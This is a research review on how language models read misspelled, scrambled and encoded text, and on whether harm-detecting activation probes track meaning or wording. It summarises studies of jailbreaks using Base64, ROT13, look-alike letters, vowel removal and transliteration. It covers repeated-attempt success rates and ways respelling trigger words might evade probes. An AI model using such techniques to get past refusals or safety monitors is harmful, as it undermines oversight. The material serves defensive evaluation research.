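Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, searched for parts of a model that respond specifically to misspellings. They gave models a definition, such as "a young swan", and asked for the word it defines ("cygnet"). They used only definitions that the model answered correctly when spelled normally, then inserted a random letter or digit into the word in each definition that mattered most for the answer.

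A typing error usually increases the number of tokens, so a component that reacts to the error may only be reacting to the extra tokens. To test for this, Tsuji and colleagues compared the correct and misspelled versions with a third, which was spelled correctly but had as many tokens as the misspelled one. They then looked for neurons, the individual units inside feed-forward networks, that were more active on the misspelled version than on either of the others. They called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

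All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues switched off the typo neurons in three Gemma models and compared the results with those from switching off the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Text | All neurons on | Random neurons off | Typo neurons off |
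|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | correct | 100% | 98% | 84% |
| | misspelled | 86% | 87% | 73% |
| Gemma 2 9B | correct | 100% | 99% | 93% |
| | misspelled | 93% | 96% | 90% |
| Gemma 2 27B | correct | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| | misspelled | 95% | 94% | 91% |

Switching off the typo neurons lowered performance by at least as many percentage points on correct text as on misspelled text. The neurons therefore appear to help with reading in general rather than form a separate spelling corrector. Some may not help with misspellings at all, since the method can't distinguish neurons that repair an error from neurons that are disturbed by it.

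There is weaker evidence for "typo heads", which are attention heads that behave differently when a text contains errors. These heads tended to spread their attention more widely. But in the two larger Gemma models, switching off randomly chosen heads did more damage than switching off the typo heads.

### Scrambled words

People can often read a word with its middle letters scrambled, as long as the first and last stay in place. In *Word Form Matters*, Wei, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, using words of at least ten letters, such as "relationship" scrambled into "relatinioshp". They measured success much as Busigin and Pinter did, by comparing the activation at the last piece of the scrambled word with the one for the intact word, but at every layer.

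At the first layer, the scrambled word and the original were unrelated. Their similarity grew through the network and came close to 1 by the final layer when a quarter of the inner letters were scrambled (two letters in a ten-letter word). When all the inner letters were scrambled, it reached only about 0.5. In the largest model, the similarity for heavily scrambled words declined in the later layers. Wei and colleagues suggest that this model starts to treat them as unrelated words instead of matching them to the originals.

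When Wei and colleagues replaced some or all of the other words in a sentence with underscores, recovery of the scrambled word stayed almost the same, even when it was fully scrambled. Tsuji and colleagues concluded that models do use the wider context to deal with typing errors, but they inferred this partly from other research on middle layers and didn't test it by removing the context.

The choice of words may also explain why context mattered so little in Wei and colleagues' results. The letters of a long word usually fit only one English word, so context adds little. But a misspelled short word can be ambiguous. For example, "fom" could be "from" or "form", and a model needs the rest of the sentence to tell which.

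### From recognising words to answering questions

A model that recovers most of the words in a question can often still answer it. Zheng and colleagues also split the text of the 20 benchmarks mentioned earlier into single characters. The table shows the average share of normal performance that each model kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
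| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Performance generally fell as the pieces became smaller. The effect also varied widely between tests, which the averages don't show. On an easy set of science questions, random splits lowered Qwen's score by 2.2 percentage points and OLMo's by 37, from 85.4% to 48.4%. Most of these questions have four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. OLMo therefore kept 57% of its raw score but only about 39% of its advantage over guessing.

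All three models had received instruction tuning, which is training on example requests and answers. Models without it were much worse at responding to text in unusual tokens. When Zheng and colleagues gave these models requests split into single characters, the models often produced misspelled nonsense such as "I aam glade tio hear", sometimes with traces of a relevant answer.

Llama-3.1-8B still recognised words given in unusual tokens. Asked to repeat such a word, it was right 90.8% of the time before instruction tuning and 92.0% after. Neither version could reliably tell a correctly spelled word in unusual tokens from a real misspelling. On a test where guessing would give 50%, the model scored 48.2% before tuning and 55.8% after.

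Zheng and colleagues conclude that both versions understand the words but treat the text as misspelled. A model without instruction tuning has learned to continue whatever text it receives, so it continues the apparent misspellings. Instruction tuning teaches it to answer someone else's message fluently, however that message looks.

In a further experiment, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on requests and answers and measured what share of the words in its output were among the 10,000 most common in English. The share was 79% when the training examples clearly marked where the request ended and the answer began, but 7% when the two ran together. This supports the view that instruction tuning mainly improves what the model does with the words. A garbled answer therefore doesn't show that the meaning of the words was missing from the activations.

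Results from English alone also overstate how robust models are. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covered 27 languages and six tasks. Splitting the text at random lowered average performance by about 24% for Llama-3.1-8B, 11% for Qwen3-8B and 10% for Gemma-3-12B. Splitting it into single characters lowered performance by 41%, 16% and 21%, respectively.

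Performance tended to drop more in languages whose words the tokenizer already divides into many pieces. A tokenizer's vocabulary is limited, and English usually takes up a large share of it. Most of the drop remained when the researchers used only alternative splits with almost the same number of tokens as the normal one, so longer inputs weren't the main cause.

### Which layers and positions keep a trace of the change?

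Even when a model recovers the words, the activations usually don't return exactly to their normal values. In the best fifth of Busigin and Pinter's split words, the mean canonicity was 0.97. Two activations of equal length with that similarity differ by a vector about a quarter of their length. The effect on a probe depends on how much of that difference lies along the probe's weights.

Some of the difference can reach the end of the prompt, where last-token probes take their activation. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) gave OLMo-2-7B coding problems in normal and alternative tokens and compared the final-token activations, using versions of the model saved at different points in training. The average shift shrank as training progressed but didn't disappear, and typing errors produced a similar pattern. At the model's output, after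 a final normalisation step, the shift grew during training instead. That step rescales the activation and is the only operation since the previous measurement, so the growth may partly reflect a change of scale.

The language study used the final-layer activation at the same position, a sentence's last token, to find the sentence's translation in another language. Splitting the same text into unusual tokens made the matches less accurate in all three models. A harm probe at that position could lose accuracy in the same way.

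Middle layers may be a better choice for a harm probe. *TokDrift* (2025), a study of small changes to computer code that alter its tokens, compared activations before and after each change and concluded that the middle layers represent meaning best. But the best layer may differ between models. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how clearly each layer separated misspelled Korean questions from correct ones, and selected a different layer for each model where necessary. A layer that separates them clearly is useful for detecting misspellings, but a harm probe may work better at a layer where their activations are similar.

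A probe in the first few layers may use activations from before the model has assembled the word, especially if the word is split into many pieces. A probe in the final layers may pick up differences related more to predicting the next token than to the meaning of the request. The choice of layer between these extremes also matters, since Kaplan and colleagues identified misspelled words most often around the middle of Llama 2-7B, well after the first steps of detokenization.

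Choosing which tokens a probe reads involves a similar trade-off. Only the last piece of a word can represent the whole word, so a probe that averages over every token includes activations from unfinished words, and splitting a word into more pieces adds more of them. A probe that reads a single token avoids this dilution but depends on that token being undisturbed. David and colleagues found that a typing error's effect is strongest at the altered word and fades within a few tokens, so reading slightly later could make a large difference.

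## How often do misspelled or encoded requests get harmful answers?

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection that includes typing errors, slang, computer code and encoded data. Later safety training uses far less text and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, most of which are in plain writing. The model may therefore be able to read an encoded harmful request that it hasn't learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) named this problem mismatched generalization.

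A failure to refuse, like evading a detector, leads to harm only if the model understands the request well enough to give a useful answer. If a model understands a share u of harmful requests and gives harmful help with a share n of those, its rate of harmful answers is u × n. A model that understands 90% of the requests and helps with 2% of those has a rate of 1.8%, the same as a model that understands 4% and helps with 45% of those. The first model's rate is low because it refuses well, but the second's is low only because it understands so few requests, and it would become dangerous if it understood more.

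### Telling harmful answers from useless ones

Many early studies counted any answer without a refusal as a success for the attacker. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced a benchmark of 313 harmful requests and a grader that also considers whether the answer would help. For each answer, a language model decides whether it is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, from 1 to 5. After rescaling the two ratings to run from 0 to 1, the grader computes

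score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. An answer rated 2 for specificity and 4 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.5. The instructions treat an answer with nothing relevant in it as a refusal, so fluent text on another subject scores 0.

Souly and colleagues compared several graders with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A simple search for refusal phrases overestimated harm by an average of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the StrongREJECT grader overestimated it by 0.01. One reason is that methods of getting past a model's refusals often make its answers worse. When Souly and colleagues applied 37 such methods to harmless exam questions, the methods best at avoiding refusals tended to lower GPT-4o's exam score the most. From reading answers, they also had the impression that unusual encodings were especially damaging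 to quality.

The measured success rate can still depend heavily on the grader. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translated harmful requests into four less widely used languages and gave them to three models. The success rate was 96.0% when graded by a phrase search and 2.7% when graded by a language model following the StrongREJECT instructions. One of the models had often just translated the request back into English. Translation changes more than the surface of a text, but a phrase search would also wrongly count a reply as a success when the model had misread an encoded request.

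### Readable and unreadable changes

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) tested five open models on harmful requests altered in three ways. Base64, a standard encoding for computer data, turns "table" into "dGFibGU=". ROT13, a simple letter cipher, turns it into "gnoyr", and removing the vowels leaves "tbl". The table shows how often each model gave an answer that a classifier judged harmful, before the safety training that is the paper's main subject.

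| Model | Plain text | Base64 | ROT13 | Vowels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 3.0% |

Base64 and ROT13 produced fewer harmful answers than plain text, most likely because the models couldn't read them, although Coalson and Hong did not test this. Removing vowels, which leaves text much easier to read, was the only change that raised the rate of harmful answers. The rise is clear only for Llama 3 8B. If the test used the same 200 requests as the main experiments, the 95% confidence intervals for that model are about 1–6% for plain text and 6–14% without vowels. For the other models, the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

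The risk may therefore be greatest for changes that a model can still read but that its safety training didn't cover. These changes differ between models. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), none of the models tested could decode ROT13, and Llama 3.1 8B couldn't decode Base64 either. Qwen2.5 14B and 32B did better with Base64, and 21% and 18% of their answers to encoded harmful requests, respectively, scored above 0.3 on the StrongREJECT scale.

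That threshold is low, since ratings of 2 and 3 out of 5 meet it. The 14-billion-parameter model had a rate of only 1.5% in Coalson and Hong's test, which used different requests and a different grader. All five models in that test date from 2023 or 2024 and are small by current standards, so a near-zero rate for Base64 may not hold for newer models that read it easily.

### Separating safety from confusion

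A model may give few harmful answers because it refuses the requests or because it misunderstands them. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, counted the two separately. Maddula took 300 harmful requests in six categories, including cybercrime and disinformation, and made six altered versions of each. The originals and altered versions, 2,100 prompts in all, were given to five open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters.

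Simple rules and a language model sorted the 10,500 answers into four outcomes. "Harmful compliance" means the tested model understood the request and gave practical help, and "safe response" means it understood but gave none. "Comprehension failure" means it misread the request, and "indeterminate" means the answer was too empty or garbled to classify. The table omits indeterminate answers because they made up at most 1.3% of the answers to any version.

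| Version of the request | Harmful, all five models | Harmful, without Mistral 7B | Safe, all five | Misunderstood, all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 22.9% | 5.8% | 76.9% | 0.3% |
| Emojis added | 20.3% | 0.7% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| Invisible characters added | 17.2% | 0.9% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
| Look-alike letters | 16.9% | 6.4% | 76.3% | 6.3% |
| Digits in place of letters | 2.4% | 0.9% | 60.4% | 36.5% |
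| Mixture of changes | 2.4% | 0.0% | 62.4% | 34.5% |
| Base64 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 32.9% | 65.6% |

Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 91% of the plain requests and produced 85% of all the harmful answers in the study, so the averages mostly reflect that one model. For the other four models, only requests written with look-alike letters got harmful answers about as often as plain requests did. Several versions also added emojis or a few extra words, so their rows don't show the effect of a single change.

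Some changes also turned a safe outcome into a harmful one, which the averages don't show. Counting each model's answer to each request separately, the plain request did not get a harmful answer in 1,157 cases. Look-alike letters led to a harmful answer in 46 of these (4.0%), emojis in 26, invisible characters in 18, and each of the other versions in 10 or fewer. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, because Maddula sampled each answer only once, with default settings that normally include some randomness. Repeating the plain requests might also have produced a few harmful answers.

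Changes from a harmful answer to a non-harmful one were far more common, but they mostly came from misunderstandings. Of the 343 plain requests that got a harmful answer, 242 led to a misunderstanding when digits replaced letters, and only 67 led to a safe response. With Base64, 299 led to a misunderstanding and 34 to a safe response. Counting only harmful answers would make all of these changes look like improvements in safety.

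The outcome labels are less certain for the hardest texts. A human annotator agreed with 93 of 100 randomly chosen labels but confirmed only 19 of 29 comprehension failures in the last three rows of the table, judging six of the others safe and two harmful. If the same share of labeled comprehension failures were harmful throughout those rows, the average harmful rate of 1.6% would rise by about three percentage points, but two cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Maddula also used versions of the models compressed to run on a personal computer, and the compression may have made them worse at reading altered text.

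A larger model, GPT-OSS 20B, misunderstood only 4% of the requests with digits in place of letters. It responded safely to 94% and harmfully to 1.7%, compared with 1.0% for plain text. Maddula reports this model's results separately because part of its run used different settings. In this case, better understanding came with more refusals and hardly any more harmful answers.

### Models that can read a request but don't

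*Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) found that when a model answers on the wrong subject, it was often able to read the request. The study tested ten open models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, on harmful requests in English with digits replacing some letters, and in Arabic and Hindi written in Latin letters. The table shows the average results for English and Arabic.

| Text | Refused | Answered on topic | Off topic |
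|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| English with digits | 47.8% | 0.4% | 51.8% |
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 5.0% | 64.2% |

Specific harmful content appeared in 1.0% of all 12,000 answers, and in at most 4.5% for any one model and type of altered text. When digits replaced letters, models refused about half as often, but they also gave fewer on-topic answers. On-topic answers were often harmless, for example because they only gave safety warnings.

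Bin Safi then tested whether the model understood altered requests, without asking it to answer them. The model was shown each request with four similar possible meanings, and the test recorded which one the model rated most likely. Qwen3 4B picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, compared with 25% for guessing. When it had to respond to such requests, it refused only 5%, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

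Models regained many refusals when they decoded the text before responding. Bin Safi asked five models to rewrite each request in its usual script or spelling and then respond to the rewritten request. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and type of text. For Gemma 3 4B on Hindi requests, the refusal rate rose from 34% to 86%.

So whether a model understands a request depends on the task as well as the model. A model that can read a request can still give an off-topic or garbled answer. But it may recover the meaning only when a question prompts it to, so the multiple-choice test doesn't show that the meaning is in its activations when it answers normally.

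### Refusing harmless requests too

The results for altered text so far don't include harmless requests, so they can't show whether a model refuses because it recognizes harm or because the text looks strange. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar themes. They replaced letters with look-alikes and added instructions telling the model that the text was encoded.

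| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, altered | Harmless, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models refused at least 91% of the altered harmful requests, but Llama refused harmless ones just as often. The instructions caused much of Llama's refusal of harmless requests. When Zhang and colleagues added them to unaltered text in a separate run, Llama refused 83% of the harmless requests. The instructions made almost no difference for Qwen, whose extra refusals came from the look-alike letters.

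A model that refuses all strange-looking text gives no harmful answers to it, but it also refuses people with harmless reasons for writing that way. A probe that flags all such text has the same problem.

### Repeated attempts and frontier models

These experiments tested models without harm probes, so their rates are upper limits on how often a harmful answer could go undetected under the same conditions. Even if a probe had missed every Base64 request in Maddula's test, only about 0.1% of those requests would have received harmful answers.

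But the limit applies to a single attempt, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts. They also gave Llama 2 7B 50 harmful requests in plain text, 100 times each, and half of the requests got at least one answer that the StrongREJECT-based grader judged harmful. Some of these may be grading errors, since grading 100 answers per request leaves more chances for a mistake. Character changes give an attacker more variations to try, and Coalson and Hong found that thousands of random ones eventually got harmful answers to most requests from two models without extra defences.

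No one appears to have published how often current frontier models give harmful answers to misspelled or encoded requests. OpenAI reported in 2026 that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Neither statement separates requests with altered spelling from other requests.

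Many of the rates for small models are low only because the models misunderstood the requests, so they are a poor substitute for rates from frontier models. Frontier models read altered text better, so their safety depends more on refusal and on detectors. Evidence from the larger open models is mixed on how well refusal works on altered text. GPT-OSS 20B still refused nearly all the requests it could read. But Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Bin Safi's study, gave specific harmful content in 4.0% of its answers to Arabic requests written in Latin letters. That was the highest rate among the ten models for that kind of text.

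## Do harm probes respond to meaning or to wording?

A probe can catch an altered request only if the feature it responds to survives the alteration. That feature may be harmful intent, as represented in the model's activations, or it may be the words and phrasing that happened to accompany harm in the probe's training data. Ordinary tests can't distinguish between these because most harmful requests in a typical dataset also contain alarming words.

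A probe that tracks intent should not flag "How can I kill a Python process?", a programmer's question about how to stop a program, but it should flag a misspelled harmful request whenever the model understands it. A probe that tracks wording should raise a false alarm on the programmer's question and may miss the misspelled request.

### Near-perfect scores that don't carry over

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue in *False Sense of Security* that probes mostly track wording. They trained probes on the last-token, last-layer activations of seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The table shows the range of accuracy across the models.

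| Test prompts | Trained with BeaverTails | Trained with ForbiddenQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| From the training datasets | 99.2–100% | 98.8–99.4% |
| Dolly (harmless) | 79.2–87.6% | 89.0–95.2% |
| HarmBench (harmful) | 10.5–30.5% | 0.0–7.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful) | 12.1–43.4% | 0.4–15.2% |

The probes missed most harmful requests from unfamiliar datasets, and using larger models didn't consistently help. Sentence form may explain part of the failure, although Wang and colleagues didn't test this. ForbiddenQuestions contains mostly questions, while AdvBench and HarmBench contain mostly commands, like the harmless instructions in Alpaca. A probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful and commands as harmless would do very well on the training datasets but misclassify almost all of AdvBench.

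A probe's accuracy also depends on its threshold. A probe can score harmful prompts higher than harmless ones and still score nearly all of both below the threshold, so near-zero accuracy on harmful prompts doesn't mean the activations contain no useful signal.

A classifier that only counts words and short word sequences did almost as well as the probes on prompts from the training datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most combinations of datasets. So high accuracy on these prompts is not evidence that a probe uses anything beyond the wording.

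To separate phrasing from content, Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. A question about making something dangerous, for example, became one about making bread. Probes trained on the original prompts wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless versions of AdvBench and HarmBench, the probes classified between 83% and 100% of them as harmless, which shows that phrasing alone had caused most of the false alarms.

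Alarming words also caused false positives. XSTest, a test suite for excessive caution, contains 250 harmless prompts like the one about the Python process. The probes flagged 40–80% of them.

Probes on later layers caught more of the harmful requests in AdvBench than probes on the first layer, but still missed over half. In three of the models, first-layer probes were 94–98% accurate on the training datasets, although the model has done very little processing by then, but they caught only 23–33% of AdvBench. Probes on a middle layer caught 32–46%, and those on the last layer 34–43%.

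The same three models answered correctly at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets when asked directly whether a prompt was harmful. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models recognise harm but the probes fail to use that knowledge. However, the comparison didn't include harmless prompts with alarming words, which are the hardest cases for probes, so it doesn't show how well the models would handle them.

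### Which words raise the score?

Applying a probe to every token shows where in a text its score rises. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained 55 probes on Llama 3.1 8B, each for a different kind of harm, and ranked the words in 300 passages by score. The top ten words for employment scams included some with a plausible connection to the subject, such as "website" and "culprit", and others with none, such as "say", "top" and "stopped".

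The word "the" scored 0.94 out of 1 on the weapons probe, tying for the highest score in the list. Nine of the top ten words for weapons were also in the top ten for data theft, although the two probes used different layers. The shared words included the place names "Halifax" and "Fairfield", which have no obvious connection to weapons or stolen data.

These lists are weaker evidence of keyword matching than they seem. The activation at "the" also carries information from earlier words, so the word's high score may come from an alarming sentence before it. Several of the shared words are names, which suggests the words come from the same few passages. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful and ten harmless prompts, and average accuracy on unfamiliar data was 65%. A probe trained on so few examples may pick up accidental patterns that it would not learn from a larger set.

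High scores on individual words can still cause practical trouble, as in the false alarms over technical terms that He and colleagues described.

### Holding back a whole dataset

The failures on HarmBench and AdvBench came from probes trained on only two datasets. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, malicious instructions hidden in emails or documents, and ordinary harmless text.

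Developers usually pool their datasets and set aside a random share of the prompts for testing, so prompts from every dataset appear in both training and testing. Eleven of Fomin's datasets each contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe that recognises which of these a prompt came from can classify it correctly. The probe may recognise the dataset from formatting, length or subject matter, without detecting harm.

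Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes this advantage. The developer trains the probe on every dataset except one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. The results below are AUROCs.

| Model | Random split | Leave one dataset out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

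The test included work emails from the energy company Enron, all of them harmless. The Llama probe flagged fewer than 1% of these emails when its training data included other Enron emails, and 17% when it included none.

Some of the drop in AUROC may come from how Fomin combined the results, because each dataset's scores come from a differently trained probe and may not be on quite the same scale. But accuracy also fell on individual datasets, by 1 to 25 percentage points on the six that had their own test sets.

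It is less clear that recognising datasets causes the whole gap. A classifier using the same activations identified a prompt's dataset 89% of the time, so that information was available to the probe. Fomin also used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into more interpretable features, and found that 14 of the 50 most influential features depended heavily on one dataset being in the training data. Removing all 14 changed the AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features compensated. Seven standard remedies didn't close the gap either.

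More varied training data seems to help. The Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench without training on it, compared with 15–42% for the same model in Wang and colleagues' experiments. But it caught only 43% of HarmBench. Reading the activation just before the model's answer instead of at the end of the user's message raised detection on HarmBench to 65%, but lowered it on a dataset of malicious emails from 71% to 29%.

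### Asking the model to classify the request

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, tried to improve a probe's performance on unfamiliar datasets by adding a short instruction after the user's message. The instruction tells the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as malicious or benign, and the probe uses the activation at the end of the instruction. The service then returns to the model's saved state from before the instruction and generates the answer from there, so the user sees no difference. The instruction adds 29 tokens of processing.

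To find out which part of the instruction matters, David and Fomin also tried a version that asked the model to choose between the meaningless labels "A" and "B". The table gives averages over nine datasets containing malicious prompts, each left out of training in turn.

| Model | Measure | No instruction | "A" or "B" | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AUROC | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
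| | TPR at 1% FPR | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | AUROC | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| | TPR at 1% FPR | 30% | 34% | 35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | AUROC | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | TPR at 1% FPR | 18% | 35% | 42% |

Asking for a classification raised AUROC in 22 of 27 combinations of model and dataset. The meaningless labels "A" and "B" worked almost as well as the real ones on this measure, so the gain didn't depend on including words like "malicious" in the prompt. But at the strict threshold, naming the real categories improved results considerably for Llama and Gemma, while "A" and "B" made them worse for Llama.

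The classification instruction seems to help Gemma by making the direction that separates malicious from harmless activations more consistent across datasets. The average cosine similarity between the datasets' directions was 0.18 without the instruction and 0.90 with it, which gives a probe trained on some datasets a much better chance of working on the rest. Llama and Qwen already had directions that carried over well, so there was less room for improvement.

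Despite the improvement, the probe still caught fewer than half of the malicious prompts at a 1% false positive rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, even with the real categories named. On one dataset, the Qwen probe caught 0.5%. David and Fomin claim only that their probe's readings carry over better to new data, not that it detects harmfulness itself.

### Is there anything beyond the words?

Comparing a probe with a classifier that reads only the text shows whether the activations add anything. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, made this comparison on XSTest, which contains harmless prompts with alarming words and harmful prompts with the same words. Tsatsos tested both detectors on groups of matching prompts that were left out of training, so neither could succeed by memorising those words. The best text-only classifier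 had an AUROC of 0.73, while probes on four models reached 0.88–0.93.

The advantage shrank on prompts from a different source, OR-Bench, where the probes scored 0.67–0.84 and the text-only classifier 0.64. The probes flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded dangerous but at most 3% of everyday instructions. The probes were evidently using more than individual words, but they were partly detecting whether a prompt sounded harmful.

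*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) made the test harder by pairing each harmful request with a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. Probes on five models had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on ordinary data but only 0.70–0.86 on the 70 main pairs. Text-only classifiers fell further, from about 0.98 to about 0.55, which is close to chance. The probes scored the harmful request above its partner in 83–93% of pairs, so they responded to something the text-only classifiers missed.

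That signal was too weak to support a usable threshold. At thresholds chosen on ordinary data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69–99% of the legitimate ones. At the same thresholds, they flagged no more than 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with the 40–80% that Wang and colleagues reported. The false-positive rate on XSTest thus depends heavily on the probe's training, and a low rate doesn't show that the probe detects intent.

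Training on matched pairs raised the AUROC to 0.98 or more. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) describes a similar benefit for detectors of malicious instructions hidden in other text. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data cut one classifier's false alarms on such examples from 59% to 17%.

But even success on matched pairs doesn't prove that a probe has learned meaning. When Schwarz also trained the text-only classifiers on matched pairs, they reached about 0.95. Legitimate and harmful requests on the same topic still tend to use different verbs or mention different purposes, so a classifier can learn to tell them apart by wording alone.

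### Does reliance on trigger words make respelling work?

If a probe relies on a few alarming words, misspelling them could evade it, but only if the misspelling still affects the activation at the probe's readout position and the rest of the request is not enough to trigger the probe.

As a simplified example, suppose a probe flags a request when its score, w·h + b, is above zero. The alarming word contributes 3 to the score, the phrasing contributes 1, and b is −2, so the plain request scores 2. If the word is misspelled but the model recovers it well enough to restore 70% of its contribution, the score is 1.1 and the probe still flags the request. If the model restores only 20%, the score is −0.4 and the request passes. If the word instead contributed 1 and the phrasing 3, the probe would flag the request even if the model recovered nothing of the word.

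Translation experiments suggest that a probe can rely on particular concepts without relying on their spelling. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, trained a probe on English XSTest prompts and tested it on translations, most of which share few words with the English. For Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.993 in French and 0.990 in Spanish. A probe that depended on English tokens should have done much worse. The AUROC was 0.561 in Amharic, which the model probably understands poorly.

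The prompts in this test were translations of the ones used for training, so the results show that the model represents the same request similarly across languages, not that the probe would recognise new requests. That similarity is relevant to respelling. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), a classifier identified the language of a text from another multilingual model's early activations 99.6% of the time, but only 40% of the time from its activations at layer 11. At that layer, the directions that separated harmful from harmless text in English and in Indian languages had a cosine similarity of 0.90. A probe there could respond to a dangerous word in any spelling that the model had already recognised.

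A probe on an earlier layer may not have this protection. In Balani and Panda's experiments, the best layer for separating English prompts with obvious differences was layer 13 in Qwen and layer 3 in another model, Aya. For prompts with similar wording, it was layer 23 in Qwen and layer 20 in Aya. Developers who use easy test data to choose a layer may therefore pick one where the model has not finished interpreting the text.

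The bread experiment suggests that the phrasing of the rest of the request can be enough to trigger a probe. Most prompts were still flagged after the dangerous content was replaced altogether, so misspelling that content might not do much to evade detection either. *The Illusion of Intent* (2026) suggests the opposite, because removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of its probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing. But deleting a word removes information that the model can usually recover from a misspelling, so the result doesn't show what respelling would do.

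A probe that tracks meaning wouldn't necessarily be safe either, because the model may recover the meaning too late or at the wrong token. David and colleagues measured misses after adding ordinary typing errors, which shows that recovery doesn't always protect the probe.

To test whether a harm probe responds to meaning or wording, researchers need to compare its scores on plain and altered versions of the same requests and check that the model still understands the altered versions. Schwarz tried this comparison on Qwen2.5 32B by inserting spaces or underscores into the requests. But the probe used only the first 64 tokens, and every altered request was longer than that, so any change in score could have come from losing the end of the request rather than from the altered spelling.

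## How much do ordinary typos weaken a probe?

In *Latent Undertow*, presented at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, David and colleagues made this kind of comparison with ordinary typing errors. They measured how far the errors moved a model's activations and how many more malicious messages a probe missed as a result, and checked whether models still understood the text. All three researchers work for Zenity, which sells security software for AI agents and uses probes like the one they tested.

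### How far one typo moves an activation

The first experiments used a single typo, a letter replaced by a neighbouring one on the keyboard. David and colleagues put this typo in 100 ordinary prompts of 100 to 300 words, in up to four different places, and gave the prompts to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. They used only typos that left the number of tokens unchanged, so each activation had a counterpart in the original prompt.

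At the altered token, the activation rotated by 43° to 56° on average (cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.56), depending on the model and layer, while its length barely changed. The rotation didn't shrink in later layers, although models can often identify the intended word by then. One possible reason is that the activation also helps to predict the next token, and the model may predict different text after a misspelling even if it has identified the word.

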